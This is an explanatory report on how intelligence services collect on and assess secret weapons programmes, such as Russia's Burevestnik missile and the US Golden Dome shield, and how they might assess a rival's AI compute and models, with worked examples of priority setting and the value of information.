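# Intelligence Collection on Secret Weapons Programmes and the Assessment of Rival AI Development

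## What a secret programme hides, and the terms needed to discuss it

Intelligence services have long devoted a good part of their work to foreign weapons programmes. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem, as the services try to learn how much computing power a rival has, where its computers are and what its AI systems can do. A secret programme is a state effort whose existence, scale, design or purpose the government deliberately conceals. The public may well have heard of such a programme, because some governments announce a weapon with fanfare but say almost nothing about how it works.

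Russia has done this with the Burevestnik, a nuclear-armed cruise missile powered by a small reactor, which NATO calls Skyfall. Moscow announced it in 2018 as one of several weapons meant to overcome American defences, according to Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025). When Vladimir Putin claimed a successful test five years later, outsiders still knew little about the missile and many Western experts doubted it, according to Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). In October 2025 the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, reported a flight of about 15 hours and 14,000 km. The type of engine was still secret, though outside analyses pointed to a ramjet or a turbojet, according to Euronews' *Rússia testa novo míssil nuclear. "Único no mundo", realça Putin* (2025). A ramjet relies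 on the craft's own speed to compress incoming air, while a turbojet uses a compressor driven by a turbine.

Hecla and Kemp (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have since tried to settle the matter from public material. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* relies mainly on a few video clips released by the Russian defence ministry. The factory footage shows a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck near the missile. Hecla and Kemp traced the makers and dimensions of these objects and used them for scale, which gave the missile a length of about 9.5 m and a wingspan of 5.6 m. Its long, moderately swept wings and blunt fuselage suggest that it is subsonic, and disturbances in the booster exhaust pointed to a speed of about Mach 0.79. At that speed a ramjet would need a reactor producing more than 50 megawatts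 of heat, with a power density three to five times that of any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet would need about 4.3 megawatts at cruise. A turbofan would use somewhat less energy, but its bypass duct would take up room that the reactor needs. Hecla and Kemp settle on a direct-cycle turbojet, in which outside air passes straight through the hot core.

The case against the ramjet looks strong if the publicity videos show the missile's true shape, as the whole calculation assumes. The direct cycle is less certain. Hecla told NPR that he could not completely rule out a sealed loop that carries heat from the reactor to the air, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The two present the reactor in the model as a plausible design, not a reconstruction of the real one.

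### Five unknowns

The engine is one of several things outsiders do not know about the Burevestnik. It helps to distinguish five unknowns: existence, scale, architecture, purpose and timing.

Existence covers both whether a programme is under way and whether it has produced anything that works. An observer can be sure of the first and doubt the second. Before the flight of October 2025, two American researchers claimed to have located the future launch site of Russia's Burevestnik missile. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Launch Site of Russia's Mythical Nuclear-Powered 'Burevestnik' Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* called the claim unlikely, arguing that the missile was physically and technically impossible to build, and suggested that Russia was advertising it to frighten the West. Hecla and Kemp report that Norwegian officials later confirmed a test on Novaya Zemlya in the period Russia had named,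 with a flight "significantly longer than before". That makes it hard to maintain that the missile was pure bluff, though the Norwegians gave no exact range or duration.

Outsiders sometimes know little about a secret project beyond its existence. Disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency revealed two other experimental reactors for aircraft propulsion, the VVRL-02 and VVRL-03, the first of which started up in 1974. Hecla and Kemp can add little except that the reactors used highly enriched fuel, had an output of 100 kilowatts and were decommissioned between 2003 and 2011.

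Scale is how much of something there is, whether measured in missiles, factories, staff or money. For the Burevestnik, Hecla and Kemp cite more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, at least two of which US intelligence rated as partial successes. The number of tests is a clue to the effort behind a missile but a poor guide to how many Russia could field.

A system's architecture is its parts, how they connect and what each does. A weapon's architecture determines which countermeasures would work against it. If the Burevestnik is a subsonic missile, defences that already shoot down cruise missiles have a chance against it, and Hecla told NPR that he saw no reason to expect it to be a much harder target. Architecture also determines what a sensor could pick up. A direct-cycle engine irradiates the air that passes through it, and Hecla and Kemp calculate that it would emit more than 5 terabecquerels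 of radioactive gas per megawatt-hour of flight (one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Existing monitoring networks might detect some of that gas. A sealed loop would emit much less. Test emissions like these are one kind of signature, meaning an observable trace that an activity leaves. Other kinds include heat, traffic and purchases. Governments therefore have good reason to guard a design, as the United States does with details of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield.

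A weapon's purpose is harder to establish, because the people who know it have reasons to misstate it and may disagree among themselves. Russian military commentators have described the Burevestnik as a "revenge" weapon, which suggests retaliation after an enemy has struck first. Hecla and Kemp point out that a missile able to loiter undetected by radar and arrive at a chosen moment could also serve in a first strike. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile scholar at Middlebury College, told NPR that the weapon seemed "kind of useless". Hecla guessed at why Russia built it anyway. Someone in the nuclear industry may have gained influence with Putin, or the reactor may be a step towards nuclear-powered surveillance drones or space systems, in which case the missile itself would not be the main goal.

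Timing concerns when a state will test, finish or deploy what it is building. In late August 2026 open-source analysts spotted a second Il-976, an aircraft that tracks missiles and records their telemetry, at the Rogachovo airfield on Novaya Zemlya, alongside a radar plane and several transports. *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, relayed their view that another test might be close. In October 2025 Putin had ordered preparations for the missile's deployment. An analyst could reasonably expect a test within weeks on this evidence and still not know what year the missile would enter service.

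### Secrets and mysteries

*Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye, 1996) distinguishes secrets, which somebody already knows, from mysteries, which nobody can answer yet. Nye was a Harvard dean who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, a body that prepares joint estimates for the US government. He was speaking to a commission on the future of American intelligence, and acknowledged that others used the distinction too. Secrets, he said, can be stolen, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Theft cannot resolve a mystery, because the people one would steal from do not know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

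Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, makes much the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but calls Nye's secrets "puzzles". The number, location and range of Soviet missiles were puzzles, and Washington spent billions on satellites and other systems to solve such puzzles. A mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, and an analyst can only frame it, by identifying the factors that matter and looking at how they have behaved in the past. Puzzles are hard to solve because information is missing, whereas mysteries often come with too much information, most of it noise.

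Treverton's most interesting example is Iraq. Whether Saddam Hussein had chemical or nuclear weapons looked like a puzzle, and American intelligence got the answer wrong by treating it as one. Treverton suggests that if analysts had treated it as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than he feared the United States, and so boasted of weapons he did not have. This stretches the term "mystery". Saddam knew what he had and presumably knew why he boasted, so both were secrets by Nye's test, even if the second existed only in his head. But the advice still holds. When a government has a reason to exaggerate, an assessment of its weapons should consider its motives. The writer who doubted the Burevestnik reasoned in a similar way, but seems to have been wrong about the missile.

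A programme's existence and scale are mostly secrets. Its architecture is also a secret once the designers have settled it, but early on there may be no design for a spy to steal. Purpose and timing usually combine secrets and mysteries, since a spy can steal a deployment plan but whether the plan will hold is a mystery. In an example Nye gave the commission, analysts could estimate on technical grounds that Iran would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon on its own. That time might shrink dramatically if Iran obtained nuclear material and experts from the disintegrating Soviet Union through black markets, and analysts could not have foreseen this by studying Iranian facilities.

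### From collection to verification

Collection is the gathering of raw information. American practice divides it into five disciplines, and the Burevestnik illustrates each of them.

- Human intelligence comes from people with access, whether recruited agents or people who are simply willing to talk. An explosion in August 2019 at the Nyonoksa test site killed at least five scientists from Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Doctors who had been in contact with the injured told the media of contamination with radioactive caesium, which is the kind of thing a service would hope to hear from a source of its own.
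- Signals intelligence relies on intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. These include telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile transmits during a test.
- Imagery comes from satellites and aircraft. Commercial satellites photographed both Nyonoksa and a second test site, Pankovo, during test campaigns.
- Measurement and signature intelligence deals with physical traces such as radiation, vibration or heat. After the 2019 explosion, instruments in Norway registered a seismic signal and then a spike of radioactive iodine in the air.
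- Open-source intelligence uses what anyone can read, watch or buy. The videos behind the MIT calculation belong here, and so do the public flight-tracking data that showed American WC-135 aircraft, which sample the air for radioactive particles, moving to the region around the dates of claimed tests.

The balance between these disciplines has shifted. In *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Emily Harding argues that surveillance cameras, facial recognition and biometric passports have made undercover work far more difficult, while public and commercial data now reveal some things that once required a spy. She still thinks open sources cannot fully replace clandestine collection. Nye had compared intelligence work to a jigsaw in which clandestine sources often provided several fine pieces and open material provided the picture on the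 box.

Analysis fits together the information that collectors gather and draws conclusions from it. It can fail even when collection succeeds. Israeli intelligence obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023, as CSIS recounts, but the attack still surprised Israel because officials held to their existing view of Hamas.

Estimation puts a figure or a probability on something that nobody has observed directly. An estimate should include its uncertainty. For instance, no measured weight for the Burevestnik is public, so Hecla and Kemp fitted a relationship between wing area and weight to 13 missiles of similar shape and estimated 3,340 kg, plus or minus 804 kg. Nye separates this estimative work from current intelligence, the daily headlines he used to read at the Pentagon.

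Verification checks whether a rival's declaration is true or whether the rival is following a rule it has accepted. Gerasimov's claim of 14,000 km in about 15 hours implies an average speed of about 930 km/h. Michigan Public reports that the MIT modelling gives a speed of about 575 miles an hour, or 925 km/h. The match shows that the claimed distance and time are plausible together, but not that the missile flew that far, since anyone inventing a flight would also choose a believable speed. The Norwegian confirmation is stronger evidence, because it came from a party with its own means of observation and no reason to exaggerate the missile's performance, but it supports only a long flight, not the specific distance. States can verify with their own satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means, or with the rival's cooperation.

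### The minimum about AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In training, a developer runs the model over huge quantities of data and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running the trained model means using it to answer a question or carry out a task. A single use takes far less computation than a training run, but millions of uses add up. Developers train and run models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and fast connections the chips need. A data centre is undeclared if it holds AI chips and its owner has not disclosed it to the party making the assessment.

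Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run models. Engineers count a total amount of it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The compute that goes into a training run is roughly

C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that peak which the developer achieves in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and suppose that the developer gets 40% of that for 100 days. The total comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

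Because developers own chips of many makes and ages, analysts often convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total performance. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, both of which affect how much of the peak speed a large run can reach.

Developers release some models to customers or the public and keep others internal, either because testing is unfinished or for use in their own research. Anyone with access to a released model can test its performance. Outsiders learn about an internal model mainly from leaks and what the developer publishes. The best internal model may be much more capable than the best released one, and it may lack restrictions that the developer adds before release.

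The same five unknowns apply to a rival's AI development, though the term "architecture" can mislead. AI engineers use it for the internal layout of a model, whereas an intelligence analyst would also want to know how the chips, models and research teams fit together. The number of chips a rival owns is a secret in Nye's sense, but what a model will be able to do after a training run that has just begun is partly a mystery, because its developers do not yet know.

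## Setting collection priorities when little is known

Intelligence work on a rival's AI competes for satellites, linguists and analysts with work on missiles, terrorism and foreign elections. The United States sets priorities through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), which ranks intelligence topics for each country or other actor and guides how agencies allocate resources. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. The rankings are classified, but most of the rules for producing them are public.

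### From the President to the collectors

George W. Bush ordered the National Intelligence Priorities Framework in February 2003. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), a note to staff at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, describes a matrix in the framework that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. The matrix can be pictured as a grid with topics such as "weapons in space" down the side, countries and armed groups across the top, and priority numbers in the cells.

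Intelligence Community Directive 204, which has had three versions, sets the rules for filling in the grid. The first version is *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director oversees all the US intelligence agencies. Under the 2007 rules, a cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council reviewed the list of topics and the President approved it twice a year. The director then set priorities for the countries and groups relevant to each topic. Agencies allocated collectors and analysts to match those priorities, linked each collection requirement to the priority it served, and reported back on their coverage.

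The second and third versions of ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, from 2015 and January 2021, kept this order of work but changed several details.

| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the top priorities | The President approves the topics | The President and National Security Advisor give guidance | The President and National Security Advisor decide |
| Who approves the rest | The director | The director | The director, advised by a senior expert on each topic |
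| How often | Every six months | Published yearly, reviewed quarterly | No fixed interval |
| Changes in between | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but only the director can make them |

The 2021 topic experts judge competing bids from agencies and policymakers and make a recommendation to the director. Agencies must use common codes so that an official can trace a request for satellite time back to the priority behind it. If two agencies want the same satellite, the director resolves the conflict, unless the defence secretary holds tasking authority under an agreed plan.

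The 2021 revision, signed by John Ratcliffe, then the director, also dropped a requirement that officials weigh how the exposure of a signals intelligence operation would affect foreign policy, business interests and privacy. The 2015 version had included it, as Barack Obama had ordered after Edward Snowden's leaks. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether Obama's order had lapsed, a spokeswoman for the director's office replied that it was still in effect, but the deletion remained unexplained. The revision kept only the duty to consider the risk of exposing the priorities themselves. A leaked matrix would show a rival where the Americans are looking hard and where they are not.

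In July 2022, Joe Biden changed the presidential instructions that the directive carries out. *The President's Intelligence Priorities* (White House, 2022) requires a committee of deputies to update the President's own list at least every two years, and the director's office builds the NIPF to respond to that list. The memorandum also revoked the Bush order that the 2021 directive cites as its authority. The directive seems not to have been revised since, as a list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists still showed the January 2021 text as the latest in July 2026. A later president can replace a memorandum like Biden's without publishing the new one, so the public texts are a guide to how the system works, but the rules in force today may differ.

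The required presidential review has gone from twice a year to once every two years. The longer interval makes some sense, because recruiting an agent or building a satellite takes years, and collectors who received new orders every six months would finish little. But anything urgent now depends on ad hoc changes between reviews.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain reaches a similar result with less written procedure. Officials in the Cabinet Office work on the priorities before ministers on the National Security Council approve them. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, brings together the agencies and the departments that use their reports. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence, collect against those priorities. MI5, the domestic service, largely sets its own based on its assessment of the threats. The British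 list is secret, like the American one, but ODNI's 2021 directive provides for a version of the American matrix that the United States can release to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Sharing it should help the five countries divide the work, although it could also lead them all to neglect the same topics.

Much less is public about how China and Russia set priorities. China's 2017 intelligence law puts intelligence work under the central leadership for national security, and Russia's law on foreign intelligence gives the president the power to set its tasks. Outsiders can learn from these provisions who is in charge, but not how officials rank topics or how often they revise the ranking. A Western analyst who assumes China has an equivalent of the NIPF is therefore guessing.

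### Turning a priority into questions

Suppose officials suspect that a country is building a space weapon of unknown design, so the matrix gives "weapons in space" top priority for that country. Collectors cannot act on a priority that broad. Under ODNI's 2021 directive, the managers of each collection discipline translate the priorities into requirements for their own field. An intelligence requirement is a stated question that collectors must help answer, and a good one is specific enough that someone would recognise the answer if they saw it.

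The five unknowns of existence, scale, architecture, purpose and timing are a reasonable place to start. Each question needs indicators, meaning observations that would point to one answer over another, and a deadline based on the decisions the answer will inform. In this invented case, the government must settle the design of its next satellites in a year.

| Requirement | Possible indicators | Deadline |
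|---|---|---|
| Has the rival gone beyond research and started building? | Orders for flight hardware; new test stands; engineers moving from a laboratory to a factory | 3 months, before the budget request |
| Does the weapon attack from the ground or from orbit? | For the ground, missile tests alongside new tracking radars; for orbit, satellites that release smaller objects or approach other satellites | 6 months, before designers decide how much manoeuvring fuel to carry |
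| Does it work by collision, radiation or interference? | Debris after a test; orders for unusually radiation-resistant parts; signal losses reported by satellite operators | 9 months, before designers choose shielding |
| How many could the rival field, and how soon? | Factory floor space; booster orders; crew training | 12 months, before the government decides how many satellites to buy |
| Would the rival use it first or only in retaliation? | Military exercises; command arrangements; what officials tell each other in private | No single date; review every 6 months |

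The order of collection matters because an early finding can make other evidence irrelevant. If collectors learn that the weapon attacks from the ground, they can drop satellite manoeuvres from their list, since these are no longer useful evidence about its design.

An indicator is worth watching for only if it would appear more often under one answer than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

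new odds = old odds × P(observation | orbital weapon) / P(observation | ground weapon)

Suppose analysts think an orbital weapon and a ground-based one are equally likely. They estimate a 30% chance that a satellite will make a suspicious approach to another within a year if the weapon is orbital, and a 10% chance if it is ground-based, since countries also approach satellites to inspect or repair them. If they see such an approach, the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% probability of an orbital weapon. If a year passes without one, the odds become 0.7:0.9 and the probability falls only to about 44%. An order for radiation-resistant parts would not change the probability if it is 60% likely under either design, even if it looks sinister in a report.

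All these percentages are judgements, and the harder part is often knowing what an indicator looks like. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, present this problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) expresses concern that rivals are fielding them faster than the agencies can work out their warning signs. The committee wants the director to assess whether American companies' hypersonic test flights could help by giving the agencies known signatures to study and known targets for calibrating their sensors. The same approach could work for a space weapon if engineers built test versions of the most likely designs. It would not help with a design that none of them had thought of, so the list of hypotheses should include "none of these", and collectors should report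 tests or purchases that fit nothing else on the list.

### The programme nobody has described

The matrix handles that last possibility badly. An official can rank a topic only after someone has named it, so a programme that nobody has described either has no row or falls under a broad topic with a middling rank. Because collection follows rank, a low rank brings few reports, and the lack of reports then looks like a reason to keep the rank low.

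The way the system measures performance probably makes this worse. Under its 2021 directive, ODNI uses a central library of agencies' circulated reports to track how well they respond to the priorities. A team that produces forty reports on a familiar missile will look responsive, while one that spends a year establishing that three suspicious sites are harmless may have little to show for useful work. The priorities also reflect what the policymakers who use intelligence want, and they mostly ask about dangers they have already heard of.

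These rules make some allowance for the problem. The 2007 version gave the National Intelligence Council the job of identifying long-term issues that deserved a priority. The 2015 and 2021 versions allow managers to propose priorities on the basis of information gaps as well as customers' needs. They also allow managers to propose areas for less emphasis, without which every new priority would lengthen the list.

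Ad hoc changes are the quickest remedy. The White House memorandum of 2022 lets the director, after consulting the National Security Advisor, raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time in response to an emerging threat or crisis. That is enough time to redirect a satellite or a team of analysts, but little time to recruit someone inside a weapons laboratory. The power applies to items already in the NIPF, so someone must already have identified the threat.

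A list of intelligence gaps is useful earlier, because it records what the agencies do not know and not just what they fear. Congress sometimes writes such lists into law. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, for example, includes a section on a strategy for intelligence gaps about China's investment in American-origin biotechnology. But a list includes only the gaps that the people drawing it up can imagine, and a gap with no money attached can stay on it for years. The Senate Intelligence Committee seems to have had this in mind when it considered China's plans for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It instructs the director to report on how well the agencies can collect on those plans now, how to substantially improve both staffing and collection capability, and what that would cost in each of the next five years.

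An agency would address the problem most directly by keeping a small share of its collectors and analysts in reserve, outside the ranking, to follow leads that have no priority number. None of the three versions of the directive does this. The objection is that most of these leads will come to nothing, while following them takes staff away from dangers that are certain to exist. Managers under budget pressure will also see the reserve as spare people. I still think there is a good case for a small reserve, because the ad hoc powers can't be used until someone has spotted a problem, which would be the reserve's job. It would need its own measure of success, such as how many suspicions it had confirmed or ruled out, because judging it by the number of reports it produced would get it shut down. How large it should be depends on the value of the information it might bring in.

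### Where rival AI now stands

Foreign AI poses the opposite problem to an undescribed programme, because everyone has heard of it. The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies' public statement of the main dangers to the country, calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the assessment gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. The 2025 edition had already described a national Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition treats AI less as a separate threat than as part of all the others.

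A topic's prominence in a public report is weak evidence of its place in the secret ranking. Politics also affects what the agencies publish. Defense One notes that officials discussed AI-made disinformation at length in 2024 but barely mentioned it in the 2026 assessment and hearing, after an administration hostile to work on misinformation had taken office. European officials were still warning about it that week. A reader can conclude from the assessment that American leaders care about China's AI, but cannot tell how many analysts work on it.

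Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, gave officials 90 days to review the President's priorities and the NIPF, and to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify foreign threats to American AI and to related industries such as chip design. This is mostly the counterintelligence task of finding out who is trying to steal or sabotage American work. A service can do it well and still know little about how much compute China has. The review was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. He revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind actions under it that conflicted with his own policy. Neither step revoked the memorandum by name, so its present standing is uncertain and it would be unwise to cite it as current policy.

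Congress has written more, but only the fiscal 2026 act is law; the fiscal 2027 bills are still proposals. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, reached the Senate calendar in May 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee has passed its own version. The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a final defence act.

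| Text | What it provides on rival AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, section 6601 | The NSA develops guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states, and identifies which parts of the supply chain would speed a rival's progress | Law |
| Fiscal 2026, sections 1532 and 6604 | The Pentagon may not use AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers; intelligence agencies remove DeepSeek from their systems, with exceptions for research and national security | Law |
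| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | The Pentagon sets up a steering committee on advanced AI | Law |
| S. 4615, section 701 | The NSA runs a three-year pilot to share threat intelligence with leading AI developers | Bill |
| S. 4615, section 708 | A research agency studies how hostile AI systems might interact with the agencies' own | Bill |
| S. 4615, section 709 | The director analyses the risks of an AI technology export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses it | Bill |
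| House intelligence bill | More money for the agencies to use leading AI models; more sharing of information on AI threats | Bill |

The steering committee comes closest to having a standing duty to assess rivals. Congress gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set it up. An earlier bill, S. 2604, would have required such a committee to assess adversaries' progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In its summary of the enacted section, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers strategy, the technology's development and effects, and resources, but does not mention adversaries. The duty in S. 2604 should therefore count as a proposal unless the full text of the law includes it.

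The Senate Intelligence Committee also wants counterintelligence officials to ask American AI companies, on a voluntary basis, about foreign attempts to extract a model's capabilities and use them to build or improve another model. This would provide evidence that satellites can't. The direction appears in a committee report, and S. 4615 itself is not yet law.

In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress called for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal joint judgement, on China's advances in biotechnology. It also ordered an exact count of the people in each agency who work on biotechnology threats. The public law does not call for a similar estimate of China's AI. The act's four intelligence sections on AI don't require a staff count either, and deal instead with protecting American AI and with the agencies' own use of it. A separate section on sharing intelligence about critical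 and emerging technologies may partly fill this gap, and the classified schedule that sets the agencies' budgets may fill more of it.

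## Deciding how much collection an unknown programme deserves

After officials rank their topics, managers still have to decide whether another satellite pass or another year recruiting an agent is worthwhile. Decision theorists approach this through the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing.

### What an answer is worth

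Suppose a rival is developing a weapon of known design, and analysts give it a 20% chance of working. If it works and the government has no countermeasure, the government loses $100 billion. A countermeasure costs $10 billion and defeats the weapon completely.

If the government builds nothing, it expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20. Building the countermeasure costs 10 whether or not the weapon works, so building is better. But if the government knew in advance whether the weapon would work, it would build only one time in five, at an average cost of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8.

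Now suppose the weapon could have either of two equally likely designs, and the countermeasure for one is useless against the other. A government that builds only one countermeasure pays 10 and still has a 10% chance of losing 100.

| Choice | Expected cost, known design | Expected cost, two possible designs |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Build one countermeasure | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
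| Build both | Not needed | 20 |
| Learn everything first, then build only what is needed | 2 | 2 |
| Value of learning everything | 8 | 18 |

Not knowing the design more than doubles the value of perfect information, from 8 to 18. Real sources are rarely perfect. If a source has a 30% chance of settling the matter and otherwise provides no information, a manager should pay up to 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 for it.

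Only part of the extra value comes from learning the design. Learning the design alone would let the government build one countermeasure instead of two, which is worth 10. Learning only whether the weapon works is worth 16, because the government would then build both countermeasures one time in five and nothing otherwise. When the design was known, learning whether the weapon works was worth only 8. So an unknown design also makes it more valuable to find out whether the programme will succeed.

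The result depends heavily on the 20%, which happens to be where the value of information peaks for two designs.

| Chance that the weapon works | Value of perfect information, known design | Value of perfect information, two designs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 18 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 1 | 11 |

At 5%, the government would build nothing in either case, so uncertainty about the design does not make collection more valuable. At 90%, it will almost certainly need a countermeasure, and nearly all the value of collection comes from learning which one.

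The calculation also assumes that a failed source provides no information rather than misleading information, that the rival does not change the design in response, that the government cares only about average costs, and that no single countermeasure works against both designs. If a countermeasure costing 12 did work against both, perfect information would be worth 10 instead of 18, so buying a general defence is sometimes better value than paying for collection.

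Information has no value if it can't change a decision. If no countermeasure exists against either design, learning which one the rival chose saves no money unless some other decision depends on it. The same goes for information that comes too late. A source with a 10% chance of success that reports before engineers commit to a countermeasure is worth more than one with a 60% chance that reports afterwards.

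### Lead times, surprise and bargaining

Countermeasures to a major weapon can take a decade, so a rival may need to understand the weapon long before it is finished. Donald Trump ordered Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, in January 2025. The Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A rival that wants missiles able to get through the finished shield can't wait until 2035 to find out how it works. This is a reason to spend on collection early, even though the evidence is thin then and the design may still change.

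Fear of surprise affects the value of information much more when the weapon is unlikely to work. Suppose a government is so afraid of the weapon that it treats the loss as 300 instead of 100. With two designs and a 20% chance that the weapon works, perfect information is still worth 18, because the government would build both countermeasures without it, and information would only save the unnecessary spending. At a 5% chance, tripling the loss raises the value from 4.5 to 14.5, because the government had been planning to do nothing. Fear also matters for a design that nobody has listed, since no countermeasure to it is on the way.

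Collection also helps a government bargain. Without knowing what the other side has, it may make concessions in return for the scrapping of a weapon that never worked. In a crisis, it may have only days to judge a sudden disclosure. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state that is weak on the battlefield also has a motive to bluff, and earlier collection would give the other side something to check the claim against.

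### Why states conceal some weapons and reveal others

A state that wants to deter an enemy has to reveal at least some of its strength to that enemy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an essay by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, starts from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told the Americans, so the device cannot deter them.

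In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long develop this problem into a theory of "clandestine capabilities", which rely on secrecy to be effective. Revealing such a capability may allow the adversary to find a countermeasure, but hiding it brings the state no political advantage, because the adversary misjudges the balance of power. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little incentive to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long make an exception for long peacetime rivalries, in which a state may gain more by impressing its rival for decades than by saving a surprise for a war that may never come.

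They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the capability can potentially be duplicated, which gives the state something to fall back on if the rival neutralises the first version, or if there is doubt about whether the rival could respond with a countermeasure at all. By this reasoning, a state should hide a one-off advantage that a rival could easily cancel, such as a tap on a particular cable, but might show off a submarine force that the rival would struggle to counter even after years of trying.

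If the theory is right that states tend to show weapons that are hard to counter and hide those that are easy to counter, then hidden programmes are often the ones where knowledge would help most. But a state may also hide a programme because it is failing, so secrecy alone is poor evidence that a weapon is dangerous.

In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. Diffusion complicates the first condition, because a capability that its owner can easily duplicate may also be easy for others to copy once they know it is possible. But a state doesn't have to reveal everything at once. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken examines how governments choose what to show, when and how, using cases including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A government can show an aircraft to the public and still keep its radar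 signature secret.

### How secrecy and spying feed each other

A rival has more to gain from spying when a state hides a design, and the state hides more when it notices or expects the spying. The numbers from the earlier example give a rough idea of how strong this effect is.

If the rival publishes its design, complete information is worth 8, so a source with a 30% chance of finding out whether the weapon works is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Hiding the design raises the value of complete information to 18. The new secrecy would then have to cut the source's chance of success from 30% to about 13% to bring its value back to 2.4. A smaller cut would make the programme a more attractive target.

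Even so, hiding the design hurts the other government. With a free 30% source, its expected loss is 7.6 if the design is public and 14.6 if it is secret. Both sides can therefore act sensibly and still keep increasing their spying and concealment. This escalation has limits, because each side eventually finds that doing more is not worthwhile.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome follows this pattern: the programme is public but its design is secret. In May 2025 Trump said that the architecture had been "officially selected", that the shield would include interceptors launched from satellites, and that it would stop close to 100% of incoming missiles. Seven months later the Pentagon still would not say how many interceptors it planned or whether they would be at sea, on land or in space, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. Earlier administrations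 had disclosed such details about missile defences since at least the Reagan years. An official attributed the silence to adversaries' intent to exploit the programme's breakthroughs, so the expectation of spying led directly to more secrecy.

But the Pentagon can't buy a missile shield without telling companies what to build. One of its public contract notices in December 2025 gave the propulsion speed of the space-based interceptors, the time allowed to reach a target and the altitude at which they must strike a missile as it takes off. A foreign missile designer could use such figures to estimate how quickly a rocket must finish its climb to escape. The Spokesman-Review reports that the ban on press disclosures continued while these notices came out.

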